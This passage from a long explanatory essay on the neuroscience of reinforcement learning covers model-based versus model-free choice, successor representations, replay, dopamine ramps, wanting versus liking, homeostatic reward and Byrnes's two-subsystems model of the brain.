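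More surprisingly, Daw and colleagues' brain scans showed that the error signal in the ventral striatum reflected both model-free and model-based values. A signal from a purely model-free learner should ignore the difference between common and rare transitions, even in someone whose choices take account of it. The model-based component was larger in people whose choices showed more planning.

A planner doesn't need this kind of error to plan. It has to learn where each choice leads and how good each outcome is, which requires different errors. Daw and colleagues therefore suggested that the planner helps to train the stored values. In actor–critic terms, the critic would plan and use the results to train the actor, which can't plan itself. The actor could later repeat the planner's choices without working them out again. They also cautioned that the model-based part of the scan signal may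 not have reflected dopamine.

### Is the mixture real?

Many other studies have found the same mixture. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a 2025 study of people with alcohol use disorder, estimated the average weight on planning at 0.63 and found no link between that weight and how severe the disorder was. But a fitted weight only divides people's choices between the strategies the researchers included in the model.

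One problem with this task is that a model-based learner wins no more than a model-free one, as simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) showed. Planning doesn't help because the chances of winning change slowly and stay fairly close together, a single win or loss gives little information about them, and rare transitions often make a good plan fail. A low weight on planning may therefore mean that someone sensibly saved the effort, not that they were unable to plan.

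A second problem is that a planner with the wrong model of the task can look like a mixture of planning and model-free learning. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported that many participants misunderstood the task. When the researchers explained it more fully, with a story that gave a reason for the rare transitions, people's choices became mainly model-based, with little or no sign of model-free learning. In 2023 Feher da Silva and other colleagues challenged the brain-scan result. They argued that earlier analyses of the striatal signal were flawed, and they found no model-free prediction errors in the ventral striatum when they used analyses they considered better. That finding doesn't contradict the many simpler experiments in which striatal activity follows prediction errors, because in a one-step trial a planner's prediction errors are nearly the same as a model-free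 learner's.

A person who plans might also treat "left, then the upper character" as a single action. If they won with that sequence after a rare transition, they would repeat it and so look model-free. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) reported experiments that separated model-free learning from action sequences and found evidence for both, which is probably the best defence of a model-free component in people.

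Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, object to dividing learning into model-based and model-free. To plan, a person has to pick a goal, search a model for a way to reach it and carry out the plan. If any of these steps fails, the resulting choice can look model-free. A choice can also look model-free if it follows a rule of thumb held in working memory, such as "stay after a win, switch after a loss". Conversely, a model-free learner can seem to plan if it keeps separate values for separate contexts. The two strategies also share some machinery, since both need to convert an outcome, such as a taste of apple, into a number. If a drug or an illness lowers someone's score for "model-basedness", researchers can't tell from the score which part changed.

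They also point out that people who plan more in the two-step task tend, as expected, to be more goal-directed in tests of habit, but that researchers have had trouble linking model-free choice to habits. That difficulty fits the evidence that habits may be records of past actions rather than past rewards. The two-step results are good evidence that people use knowledge of a task's structure, but much weaker evidence that the rest of their behavior comes from a single model-free system.

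### Three ways to plan less

The brain could also get much of the benefit of planning without searching through a model at every choice. One way is to store predictions about places instead of predictions about reward. The *successor representation* records, for each situation, how often the learner can expect to be in every other situation later on, with distant visits discounted. Multiplying each expected visit by the reward found there and adding up the results gives the value:

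V(s) = sum over all s′ of M(s, s′) × R(s′)

M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ after starting from s, and R(s′) is the reward at s′. Suppose the woman always walks from the office door to the street and then to the café, and her discount factor is 0.9 per step. From the door, M for the café is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If lunch there is worth 8, the value of being at the door is 0.81 × 8, or about 6.5. When she hears that lunch is now worth only 2, that value falls to about 1.6 at once, without her having to search through future steps or eat a bad lunch first. But if the street is closed, M for the café is still 0.81 even though she can't get there that way, and it stays wrong until she has experienced the detour or replanned.

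A learner of this kind should therefore adapt quickly when rewards change and slowly when routes change. Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested this in 2017 and found that people adapted to both, but better to changed rewards. This fits a successor representation combined with some planning. The two-step task can't distinguish the two, because its routes never change, so a learner that has stored "left leads to pink 70% of the time and blue 30%" makes the same choices as a planner. How people learn such predictions is still unclear. Researchers have mostly assumed that they use a TD rule, but Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) note in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* that hardly anyone had tested this, and they used people's reaction times to test it.

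Another way is to plan in advance. Suppose the woman's values for setting out from the door and for being on the street are both 8, her learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discounting. One lunch worth 2 lowers the value of the street to 8 + 0.5 × (2 − 8) = 5. The value of setting out is still 8, because simple TD learning would lower it only the next time she walked from the door to the street. If she mentally replays the walk that evening, the remembered step from door to street gives an error of 5 − 8 = −3, which lowers the value of setting out to 6.5. A second replay lowers it to 5.75. By the next day she is less inclined to go, though she hasn't had another lunch there.

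Richard Sutton's Dyna algorithm trains a model-free learner on experiences that it generates from a world model. The brain seems to do something similar through *replay*. Cells in a rat's hippocampus that fire in sequence along a path fire again in the same or the reverse order while the animal rests. In people, Yunzhe Liu and colleagues reported in 2021 that magnetic recordings from the scalp showed sequences running backwards through a task after a reward, at about 160 milliseconds per step. The sequences were for paths the person had not just taken, and stronger replay went with better learning about those paths. These are correlations, and nobody has yet blocked replay in people to see whether that learning disappears. But if replay does train stored values, a person's choice can reflect a world model even if they did no planning when they made it.

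The third way is to recall single past events instead of keeping a running estimate. In 2017 Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw argued that people often choose this way. Suppose the woman remembers three lunches at the canteen, worth 3, 7 and 8. Their average is 6. But today is a wet Friday, like the day of the bad lunch. If she weights the three memories by how much they resemble today, at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, her estimate is 0.8 × 3 + 0.1 × 7 + 0.1 × 8 = 3.9. A running average can't do this, because it keeps no record of the weather or other details of each day.

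Memory for events helps most when someone has little experience, or when a detail turns out to matter only later, but an estimate from two or three memories is erratic. In 2017, Aaron Bornstein and colleagues tested whether individual memories influence choices by showing people reminders of single earlier trials in a gambling task. On the next choice, people were more likely to pick the option from that trial if it had paid off, and less likely if it hadn't. A delta-rule learner wouldn't react to a reminder, since the reminder brings no new reward. In a second dataset, a model that drew on a few past trials also fitted people's choices better than a running average did.

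Like working memory, recall of recent events can look like a delta rule with a high learning rate. Collins and Cockburn think it likely that the dopamine-dependent process is slow and that much fast "model-free" learning in people comes from working memory and memory for events. The patients with cerebellar ataxia had lost much of the slow process but could still use single memories, which is further evidence that the two are separable.

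### Errors about things that don't matter

All these mechanisms require knowledge of which events follow which, and a reward prediction error can't supply it. If a tone comes before a click and neither has anything to do with food, then r, V(next) and V(now) are all zero, so the TD error is also zero.

Animals learn such pairings anyway, as *sensory preconditioning* shows. A rat first hears sound A followed by sound B, and sound C followed by sound D, with no reward. Then it learns that B brings food and D doesn't. When it later hears A and C alone, it looks for food more after A than after C. It has never had food after A, so it seems to have combined two facts it learned separately, that B follows A and that B brings food.

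Costa and colleagues measured dopamine in 14 rats during all three stages. In the first stage, every sound caused a burst of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, and the bursts shrank with repetition. They shrank faster for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C, which they couldn't. The rats heard all four sounds equally often, so novelty alone can't explain the difference. The dorsomedial striatum showed the same pattern more weakly.

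Two more groups helped rule out other explanations. In five rats, the researchers reversed the order after training, so that B came before A. The response to B and D returned immediately, even though the sounds were by then familiar. In six others, they swapped the pairings, so that A came before D and C before B. The response to the second sound rose again, but more slowly, over one to three seconds. Each second sound still followed another sound, so the rats must have been expecting a particular one.

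This looks like a prediction error that doesn't involve reward. One objection is that the sounds may have had some value, perhaps because new sounds are worth investigating or because the rats had come to associate sounds with food. Costa and colleagues reply that rats won't work to hear sounds trained in this way, and that if the sounds had been rewarding, the response to A and C should have grown with training, as the response to B did once it predicted food. This is a good argument against the idea that the sounds acted like food, but a weaker one against a temporary bonus for novelty. However, such a bonus would need to depend on what came before each sound, which would make it hardly different from a prediction error.

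The last stage gave a less clear result. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* (2016) had reported that dopamine neurons fire more to A than to C in this test, which a simple TD learner can't explain because A has no stored value. Costa and colleagues expected to find the same difference in dopamine release, but in their control rats the responses to A and C were about equal, even though the rats behaved differently toward the two. Rats in which a drug had silenced the orbitofrontal cortex did not distinguish A from C, and their dopamine response to A was smaller than in the control rats. This suggests that part of the normal response to A probably came from inference, but the comparison used groups of only six and eight rats, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.043).

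Silencing the region at this late stage also helps distinguish planning from replay. If the rats had replayed "A, then B" after learning that B brings food, A would already have a stored value by the time of the test. Rats without a working orbitofrontal cortex could still use stored values, since they preferred B to D, but they showed no preference for A. This suggests that rats normally work out A's value during the test.

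According to Costa and colleagues, earlier experiments with light-controlled neurons had shown that dopamine activity is both necessary and sufficient for learning to connect two neutral cues. In *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* (2024), Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues found that rat dopamine neurons fired when a reward changed flavour as well as when it got bigger. Damage to the hippocampus removed both responses, while damage to the orbitofrontal cortex made the response to a new flavour persist when it should have faded. In a 2025 review of work on rats and people, Thorsten Kahnt and Geoffrey Schoenbaum concluded that dopamine carries much richer information than value alone. Schoenbaum's laboratory produced a large part of the rat evidence, so confirmation from other laboratories would be especially useful.

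At least one result goes against them. The review *Neural Representation of Costs and Rewards in Decision Making* describes an experiment in which monkeys usually got either one drop of juice or three, and rarely got two. Two drops matched the average reward but were still a surprise. The lateral prefrontal cortex responded to this neutral surprise, but the striatum and the dopamine region of the midbrain did not. The experiment used functional MRI, which could easily miss a small signal.

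In people, the evidence concerns how dopamine helps someone use a world model, rather than how it helps build one. In *Dopamine enhances model-free credit assignment through boosting of retrospective model-based inference* (2021), Deserno, Moran and colleagues gave volunteers L-DOPA before a task that sometimes hid which object had produced a reward. The drug made people better at using their knowledge of the task to work out afterwards which object was responsible, and that object's stored value then guided later choices. It didn't make people more model-based or more model-free overall. This use of task knowledge is close to the cooperation that Daw and colleagues had proposed, in which a world model guides what a simpler learner learns.

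### Dopamine ramps

In 2013 Mark Howe, Ann Graybiel and colleagues reported that dopamine in the striatum of rats rose steadily as the animals ran through a maze towards a reward. A trained rat can predict the reward throughout the run, so a TD error should stay near zero until something unexpected happens. Some researchers concluded that these *ramps* signal value itself and keep the animal motivated. The experiment with teleported mice counts against this, because dopamine there followed sudden changes in value rather than its level.

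The TD formula can produce a ramp if value rises steeply enough near the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9 and values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at successive positions, the errors on the three steps are 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2. Dudhabhate and Costa call this a straightforward tweak to the classic model, but ordinary TD learning would raise the earlier values until these errors vanished. The tweak works only if something prevents this, such as a representation of position that can't fit the correct values exactly. Other versions assume that the animal is unsure where it is until it sees its new surroundings, or that it forgets a little of each value between visits. Differences in discount factor between neurons could also explain the ramp, without any of these assumptions.

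A more recent account makes ramps a by-product of planning. It assumes that the animal can infer values from a map of the maze long before it has learned stored ones. The most efficient way to train the stored values is then to use the inferred ones as part of the target:

error = reward + γ × (average of inferred and stored value of the next position) − stored value of the present position

Suppose γ is 0.5 and a reward worth 8 comes after the fourth position. The rat's inferred values are correct, but its stored values have reached only half the correct level.

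| Position | Inferred value | Stored value | Ordinary TD error on leaving | Error with inferred values in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 (then reward) | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The numbers in the last column rise, and this ramp will disappear once the stored values catch up. Melissa Warden's laboratory had seen this in 2020 in mice that ran between a large reward at one end of a track and a small one at the other. Their dopamine ramps faded over many sessions and came back when the rewards were swapped. The account also explains a 2023 result from Joshua Berke's laboratory. After a rat found a reward at one spot in a maze, its next ramp towards that spot was higher, even if the rat came by a different route. A simple TD learner would have raised the values only along the path the rat had taken.

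Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, found that much simpler changes, to a sound cue or to the wait between trials, can switch ramps on and off. Their mice heard an eight-second tone and got sugar water one second after it ended. In some conditions the pitch rose or fell steadily, which told the mouse how close the reward was, and in others it stayed fixed. The wait between trials averaged either 8 or 55 seconds. Dopamine ramped up only when the pitch was changing and the wait was short. The ramps appeared on the first day of that condition and vanished on the first day of the next. Within that condition, ramps were weaker on trials that followed a longer wait.

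The mice licked in anticipation about equally in all conditions during the seconds when the ramps appeared. A second group that went through the conditions in a different order showed the same result. In a third group, which ran down a virtual hallway for sugar water, ramps again appeared only with short waits, though the change took several days and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.035).

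Floeder and colleagues predicted this from ANCCR, the model in which animals learn by looking back from a reward. The prediction follows because animals in the model look back over a shorter period when events are frequent. ANCCR has now correctly predicted an effect of spacing for the second time. TD learning could produce a similar result if mice discount the future more steeply when rewards are frequent, but nobody seems to have predicted the result that way in advance.

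Neither account explains all the results. If ramps come from a gap between inferred and stored values, it isn't clear why a longer wait between trials should eliminate them within a day, when the tone predicts the reward exactly as before. They should also fade with practice, but in the tone experiment they stayed the same for eight days. If ramps instead depend on the wait between trials, it is hard to see why they should fade over many sessions on a track and return when the rewards change places. Floeder and colleagues acknowledge that the fading doesn't fit their account, and offer only speculative explanations. An experiment could test the two accounts by keeping the waits short, training mice for several weeks and then changing the size of the reward. Fading and recovery would favour the planning account, and a constant ramp would count against it.

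### What a richer TD learner can explain

Defenders of TD learning answer most of these findings by arguing that the simple version failed because it described the situation too simply. A TD learner's states can include beliefs about hidden facts, as they did in the model that explained Qian and colleagues' results with unannounced water. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) accept in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* that the original theory is "probably too simple", but argue that a suitably generalised prediction error can account for ramps and for responses to sensory features.

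This reply is reasonable for ramps and for choices that look planned. The learner still predicts reward, and only its description of the world has changed. The drawback is the extra freedom in choosing states, which critics of TD learning already complain about.

Learning about neutral cues requires a different change. A learner that predicts only reward has no prediction error when nothing it encounters has any value, however detailed its states are. It has to predict something else, as the successor representation does by predicting future events. The TD rule can train this representation with a separate error for each event. Suppose a rat expects B after A with a strength of 0.9. The error for B is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 when B follows A, and 1 when B arrives without warning. This difference matches what Costa and colleagues saw when they reversed the order of the sounds.

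The exchange of partners is harder to explain. When D comes after A, the error for D is +1 and the error for the missing B is −0.9. These sum to 0.1, the same as when the expected sound arrives. If dopamine reflected the sum, there would be no extra response, but dopamine rose. Either different neurons carry the errors for different events, or the increases outweigh the decreases because dopamine neurons can raise their firing much further than they can lower it. Recording single neurons during the exchange would help decide between these explanations.

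Dudhabhate and Costa set about the same limit on what TD learning can explain. They think that, with several value estimates running in parallel, it can explain ramps, responses to a reward's flavour and even the immediate drop in dopamine when an animal has had its fill of a particular food, but that it can't explain learning that involves no reward. Whether a rule that compares successive predictions of neutral events still counts as TD learning is partly a matter of naming. But the error it computes would no longer be a *reward* prediction error, and a burst of dopamine would not by itself show that anything had gone better than expected.

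## What the brain treats as a reward

Every prediction error in the TD formula depends on r, the reward at the current step, but the models so far don't explain where r comes from. Before we can ask that, we have to separate four things that people call "reward".

Suppose the woman at the café is hungry and orders her soup. When the soup, an object in the outside world, reaches her tongue, innate circuits detect its salt and fat and produce a signal that drives learning. This signal is what "reward" means in the TD formula. The smell at the café door has a learned value because it has often come before the soup. She may also feel pleasure as she eats. The object, the reward signal, the learned value and the pleasure usually occur together, but not always. After three bowls, a fourth contains the same soup but produces hardly any reward signal. If the kitchen has run out of soup, the smell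 keeps its learned value until she finds out.

*Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of reward by their source. Primary rewards, such as food and water, satisfy bodily needs. Secondary rewards, such as money, get their value through association with primary ones. Goal-dependent rewards, such as finding a jigsaw piece that fits, are rewarding only because of what a person is trying to do.

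A secondary reward doesn't have to be part of r. If the woman finds a voucher for free soup, r may be zero, but the prediction error is still positive because she now expects more future reward. So we can't tell from a brain response to money whether the brain treats money as a reward or as a sign that a reward is coming.

### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recall that they believed this too, until Berridge's taste experiments changed their minds. Babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and rats do much the same. If dopamine caused pleasure, rats given a drug that blocks dopamine receptors should have licked their lips less at sweet tastes, but they didn't.

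Researchers used a toxin to remove 98–99% of the dopamine from rats' nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, yet they still licked their lips normally when a sweet solution ran into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food, but they didn't react to it with more signs of pleasure.

Berridge concluded that dopamine makes rewards and their cues attractive, a property he calls incentive salience or "wanting", in quotation marks because it needn't be a conscious desire. "Liking" is the immediate reaction to the reward itself. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) attributes "liking" to a network of small "hedonic hotspots", which are much more fragile than the large dopamine system.

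The depleted rats could still learn to dislike the sweet taste, and they gaped at it after aversion training. Taste aversion is an unusual kind of learning, but this shows that an animal can learn that something is bad with almost no dopamine in its striatum.

Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want food or drugs, but not how much they say they like them. Patients with Parkinson's disease give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes, even when they are apathetic about getting them. In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for saline and another for a very low dose of cocaine. They pressed the cocaine button more, even though they said both were placebo and the dose had no detectable effect on their feelings or circulation.

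Some human evidence suggests that dopamine does affect pleasure. In 2019 Laura Ferreri and colleagues found that L-DOPA increased the pleasure people got from music and that a dopamine blocker reduced it. Musical pleasure may depend more on anticipation than the pleasure of a sweet taste does. Osugo, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine D2/D3 receptor regulation of human reward processing and behaviour*, gave 25 healthy volunteers a dopamine blocker for a week. They report in the abstract that the drug impaired both motivation and pleasure, but the scores for loss of pleasure (p = 0.35) and loss of motivation (p = 0.18) did not change significantly. The volunteers did clearly show less emotion and speak less. The study is therefore only weak evidence for or against Berridge's view.

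*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) objects more broadly that wanting normally follows how rewarding something is, and that the two often differ only because an experimenter or an illness has interfered with dopamine. This reasonably describes everyday life, in which people mostly want what they like. But experimenters also use interference to find out whether two processes have separate mechanisms, and the results with tastes are strong evidence that wanting and liking do.

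### Why a prediction error is not a feeling

Pleasure and prediction error are different quantities. Someone who expects a lunch worth 8 and gets it has a prediction error of zero but may enjoy every mouthful, while someone who expects a lunch worth 1 and gets one worth 3 has an error of +2 even though the lunch is poor.

Reward and feeling can still be related. In 2014 Robb Rutledge and colleagues asked people how happy they were during a gambling game, and found that their answers depended on recent prediction errors. The result held in more than 18,000 people who played on their phones. However, this shows only that prediction errors influence feelings in people, who we already know have feelings. A few lines of code can calculate the same error, and the cocaine users' choices suggest that a reward can guide human behaviour without any noticeable feeling.

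Evidence of feeling has to come from somewhere else. Even a rat's lip-licking is only indirect evidence, because rats still lick their lips in response to tastes after surgeons disconnect the forebrain from the brainstem.

### Reward from bodily need

Food is more rewarding to a hungry animal, so the reward function must take account of the state of the body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a formula. They first define drive, D, as the body's distance from its ideal state:

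D = (sum over all i of |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the present level of something the body regulates, such as glucose or temperature, and h*ᵢ is its ideal level. The exponents n and m determine how quickly drive grows with distance. Reward is the drop in drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose n is 4 and m is 2, and a snack supplies two units of food. Hunger and thirst in the table are distances from the ideal level.

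| State before the snack | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger 5, thirst 0 | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Hunger 2, thirst 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Hunger 0, thirst 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Hunger 2, thirst 3 | 9.8 | 9 | 0.8 |

In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the same snack is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, punishing to a full one, and loses most of its reward value if the animal is also very thirsty. These patterns are realistic, but they give the model only limited support because Keramati and Gutkin chose the range of exponents (n > m > 1) to produce them.

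A better test is whether the model explains how animals prevent a need before it arises. In one experiment, animals received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which cools the body. Their temperature dropped sharply on the first day, but the drop disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they received the cue without ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A learner trained on the model's rewards also learns to warm up early, because this avoids the punishment of getting cold.

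The model also provides a reason to discount future rewards. Suppose an animal's drive is 9. It could eat now, which lowers its drive to 0 and gives a reward of 9. Or it could let its drive rise to 25 and eat two steps later, for rewards of −16, 0 and 25. Without discounting, both plans add up to 9, because the total depends only on where the drive starts and ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, eating now is still worth 9, but waiting is worth only about 4. Discounting keeps the animal from starving itself to enjoy a bigger relief. This argument depends on reward being a change in drive. An animal that was punished at every moment in proportion to its drive would have a reason to eat soon even without discounting.

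Food takes many minutes to reach the blood, which is too late for dopamine to reinforce eating it. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that the brain estimates a food's effect from its taste and texture. This could explain why people overeat very tasty food, if the taste leads the brain to overestimate how well the food will meet the body's needs.

*Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues, 2025) tested how hunger and thirst change the responses of dopamine neurons in mice. One tone meant that food was available and another meant water. Most of the dopamine neurons recorded responded to both tones, but more strongly to the food tone in hungry mice and to the water tone in thirsty ones. The researchers then used a drug to activate hunger-promoting neurons in the hypothalamus of mice that had eaten their fill. The average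 response to the food tone rose from 2.4 to 6.1 standard deviations above baseline, while the response to the water tone didn't change significantly. A signal of bodily need can therefore change the dopamine response to a specific cue. How the hunger signal reaches the dopamine neurons is still unknown, since the hunger-promoting neurons don't connect directly to the ventral tegmental area.

The mice had been hungry before, so they could have learned separate values for the tones when hungry and when full. An experiment that Mike Robinson and Berridge published in 2013 rules this out for salt. Whenever a certain lever appeared, rats got a solution as salty as the Dead Sea in their mouths, so they learned to turn away from it. The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that created a severe need for salt, a need they had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, the rats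 approached and nibbled it before tasting the salt again. A value stored from the earlier trials would still have been negative, so it can't explain why they approached.

*Reward Bases* (2024) proposes that the brain keeps a separate prediction for each type of reward and multiplies each one by the current need for that reward. If a lever predicts one unit of salt and the weight on salt is −2, the lever is worth −2. When the body runs short of salt and the weight changes to +3, the lever's value immediately becomes +3. The successor representation similarly separates what will happen from how good it is.

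### Information and recent experience

Animals seek information even when they can't use it, which bodily need doesn't explain. In 2009 Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka had monkeys choose between two coloured targets. After one target, a symbol showed whether the coming drink of water would be large or small. After the other, the symbol was unrelated to the amount. The choice had no effect on how much water the monkeys got, but they soon strongly preferred the informative target.

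If a large drink is worth 10, a small one 0, and each is equally likely, a standard TD learner values both targets at 5. Yet dopamine neurons fired more for the informative target, and the same neurons also signalled how much water to expect. Information may contribute to r directly, or looking forward to a drink that is certain to be large may itself be rewarding. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but either way the brain's reward function must include more than water.

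The size of the reward signal also depends on what other rewards were possible. In 2005 Philippe Tobler, Christopher Fiorillo and Wolfram Schultz showed monkeys pictures that each predicted one of two amounts of juice. A drop of 0.15 millilitres raised dopamine firing when the alternative was 0.05 and lowered it when the alternative was 0.5, as any prediction error would. Unexpectedly, the neurons distinguished the two amounts about equally well whether they differed by 0.1 millilitres or by 0.45, as if they had rescaled the error to fit the range.

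Similar rescaling can lead people to make bad choices. In 2018 Sophie Bavard and colleagues had people learn about options in pairs, some with prizes of ten cents and others with prizes of one euro. Later the researchers paired the options differently. People tended to prefer a 75% chance of ten cents, worth 7.5 cents on average, to a 25% chance of a euro, worth 25 cents. The ten-cent option had been the better one in its original pair, while the euro option had been the worse one in its pair.

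Molinaro and Collins suggested in 2023 that such results may arise because people give themselves an extra reward for reaching a goal, rather than from rescaling. The goal in this case is to get the better of the two outcomes on offer. Their explanation requires that people can treat almost any outcome as a reward if they have chosen it as a goal.

### Goals that people adopt at will

Molinaro and Collins (2026) tested this ability by giving students the RLWM task from the working-memory experiments, always with six pictures, each shown 12 times. A correct press earned a point in some blocks and produced an abstract image in others. Before each trial, students saw two such images, one labelled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal", and only the label made an image worth getting.

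The students learned from these images, but less well than from points. The first experiment, with 54 people in the analysis, used between one and four pairs of images per block. Even with a single pair, accuracy was between 3 and 10 percentage points lower than with points, and it fell further with more pairs. Only one pair mattered on any trial, and people recognised the goal images about equally well in all the blocks. But they seem to have tried to keep track of the whole set, which used up working memory they needed for learning the keys.

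Molinaro and Collins propose that people overcome this by compressing the reward function into a simple rule, which can then move into long-term memory. In their second experiment, 51 people saw eight geometric figures in each block with images. In some of these blocks, one feature separated goals from nongoals; for instance, every filled figure was a goal. In others, people had to consider shape, colour and filling together. People learned the correct keys better when a simple rule worked, by between 3 and 13 percentage points, even though the number of figures and how often each appeared were the same.

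The main weakness of this experiment is that people were also much worse at recognising goals when there was no simple rule. Someone who mistakes a goal for a nongoal will learn the wrong thing from a correct press. The difference in learning remained when the researchers controlled statistically for such mistakes, so mistakes probably don't explain all of it.

Four more experiments tested other explanations. In one, repeating the goal images more often didn't help when there were too many to hold in mind. In another, learning suffered when the same image was a goal on some trials and a nongoal on others. People also tended to learn better in the condition where they recognised goals faster, though faster recognition could be a result of better learning.

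The study shows that people can, within seconds, turn an arbitrary image into something that works like a reward, and that doing so takes effort. In earlier brain scans, such goals engaged some of the same deep brain regions as ordinary rewards. The study doesn't explain how people compress a goal or where in the brain this happens, and the participants were all undergraduates at one university.

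### Songs matched to a memory

A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult tutor and then practises for weeks until his own song resembles it. No one gives him food for singing a note well, so his brain has to produce the teaching signal itself.

In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in singing finches while a computer distorted the sound of one syllable about half the time. The neurons fired less just after a distorted syllable and more when the syllable was undistorted. Playing the birds a recording of the same sounds had no such effect, so the neurons weren't just responding to an unpleasant noise. They responded as if a well-sung syllable were a reward the bird only partly expected.

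In 2025 Jonathan Kasdin and colleagues showed that dopamine also tracks how well young finches sing during natural practice. It rose after versions of a syllable that were closer to the bird's eventual adult song, and birds were more likely to repeat versions followed by more dopamine. According to an essay in Asterisk, the error signals are weaker when a male sings to a potential mate, which makes sense because that is a bad time to experiment.

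Each bird imitates its own tutor, so the reward here depends on something the bird has learned. Evolution could have supplied the tendency to copy a song, but not the particular song the bird copies. It is still unclear exactly how the brain compares the sound the bird makes with its memory of the tutor's song.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

People face the same problem on a much larger scale. Friends, debts and reputations matter to them, but genes can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent a particular friend. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has proposed a general solution. It is mainly a theory of the brain, but he hopes it will also help designers make a future brain-like AI that cares about people.

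In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), part of an online series, Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems by whether their contents are learned. The *learning subsystem* is more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. Its wiring and learning rules are innate, but its output is useless until experience trains it. The *steering subsystem* is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains innate rules, such as "when cold, get goosebumps", and supplies the rewards and other teaching signals. A squirrel and a human can have similar learning subsystems but learn very different things because their steering subsystems reward different things.

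The steering subsystem has its own sensory processing. A mouse runs away when a dark shape expands overhead, and Byrnes argues that this reflex can't rely on the visual cortex, because genes can't specify in advance where in the cortex that pattern will be represented. The reflex instead uses a simpler visual system in the midbrain.

Byrnes's model connects these innate rules to learned ideas through *thought assessors*, small circuits, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, that each learn to predict one signal from the steering subsystem. Suppose a spider runs across a child's desk. An innate detector triggers alarm, and an assessor for alarm learns which activity in the cortex came just before it. After a few such events, the word "spider" is enough to activate the assessor, which can then trigger alarm without any signal from the detector.

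*Big picture of motivation*, a later post in the series, describes how this could produce a decision:

1. The cortex produces a thought, such as "I'll go to the café".
2. Hundreds or thousands of assessors respond to it, each with a prediction about one innate signal, such as a salty taste, a fright or tears. One of them predicts how good the thought is overall.
3. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with information from the body and decides how good the thought really is. It can accept the assessor's overall estimate or override it.
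4. A good thought persists and can start an action. A bad one disappears, and the cortex produces another.
5. The steering subsystem's signals then train the assessors to predict better and the cortex to produce better thoughts.

In actor–critic terms, the cortex roughly combines the actor with a world model, and the assessor for overall goodness is the critic. The override explains why the rats suddenly approached the salt lever. The critic still predicted something bad, but another assessor predicted salt, and the steering subsystem detected that the body needed salt.

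### How an innate circuit could respond to a friend

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes tries to explain why another person's happiness can be rewarding. Suppose your friend Ana walks into the office, smiling. Innate detectors for faces and voices switch on a signal that roughly means "I am thinking of another person". Later, an assessor can switch on the same signal when you only think of Ana.

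The signal briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily feelings, so any feeling the cortex represents at that moment comes from what one knows about Ana, who looks pleased. An assessor that learned to recognise pleasure from one's own experience also responds to this feeling. Because the signal for "another person" is on, the steering subsystem treats the pleasure as Ana's.

A second innate variable represents whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. If they are a friend, their pleasure counts as good and their distress as bad, which motivates helping them. If they are an enemy, this is reversed, which produces spite. The response is stronger when one is more alert on meeting the person, so a boss's mood matters more than a neighbour's.

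Byrnes argues that the same circuit makes people want others to like them. It responds most strongly when two people make eye contact, and at that moment each is usually thinking about the other. A person therefore learns to want others to feel pleasure at seeing them, as well as pleasure in general.

### Evidence and conjecture

The best-supported claim in the proposal is that innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem influence what an animal finds rewarding. The experiment with hunger neurons shows this for food. The essay in Asterisk cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory that identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. There is also good evidence that the brain has many different teaching signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which supply different compartments of their main learning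 centre, and in mice the dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum differs greatly from the one in the nucleus accumbens.

The essay also cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had stored many specific instructions there. This evidence is weaker because these regions also control breathing, hormones and body temperature, which could require many cell types whether or not the regions guide learning in the rest of the brain.

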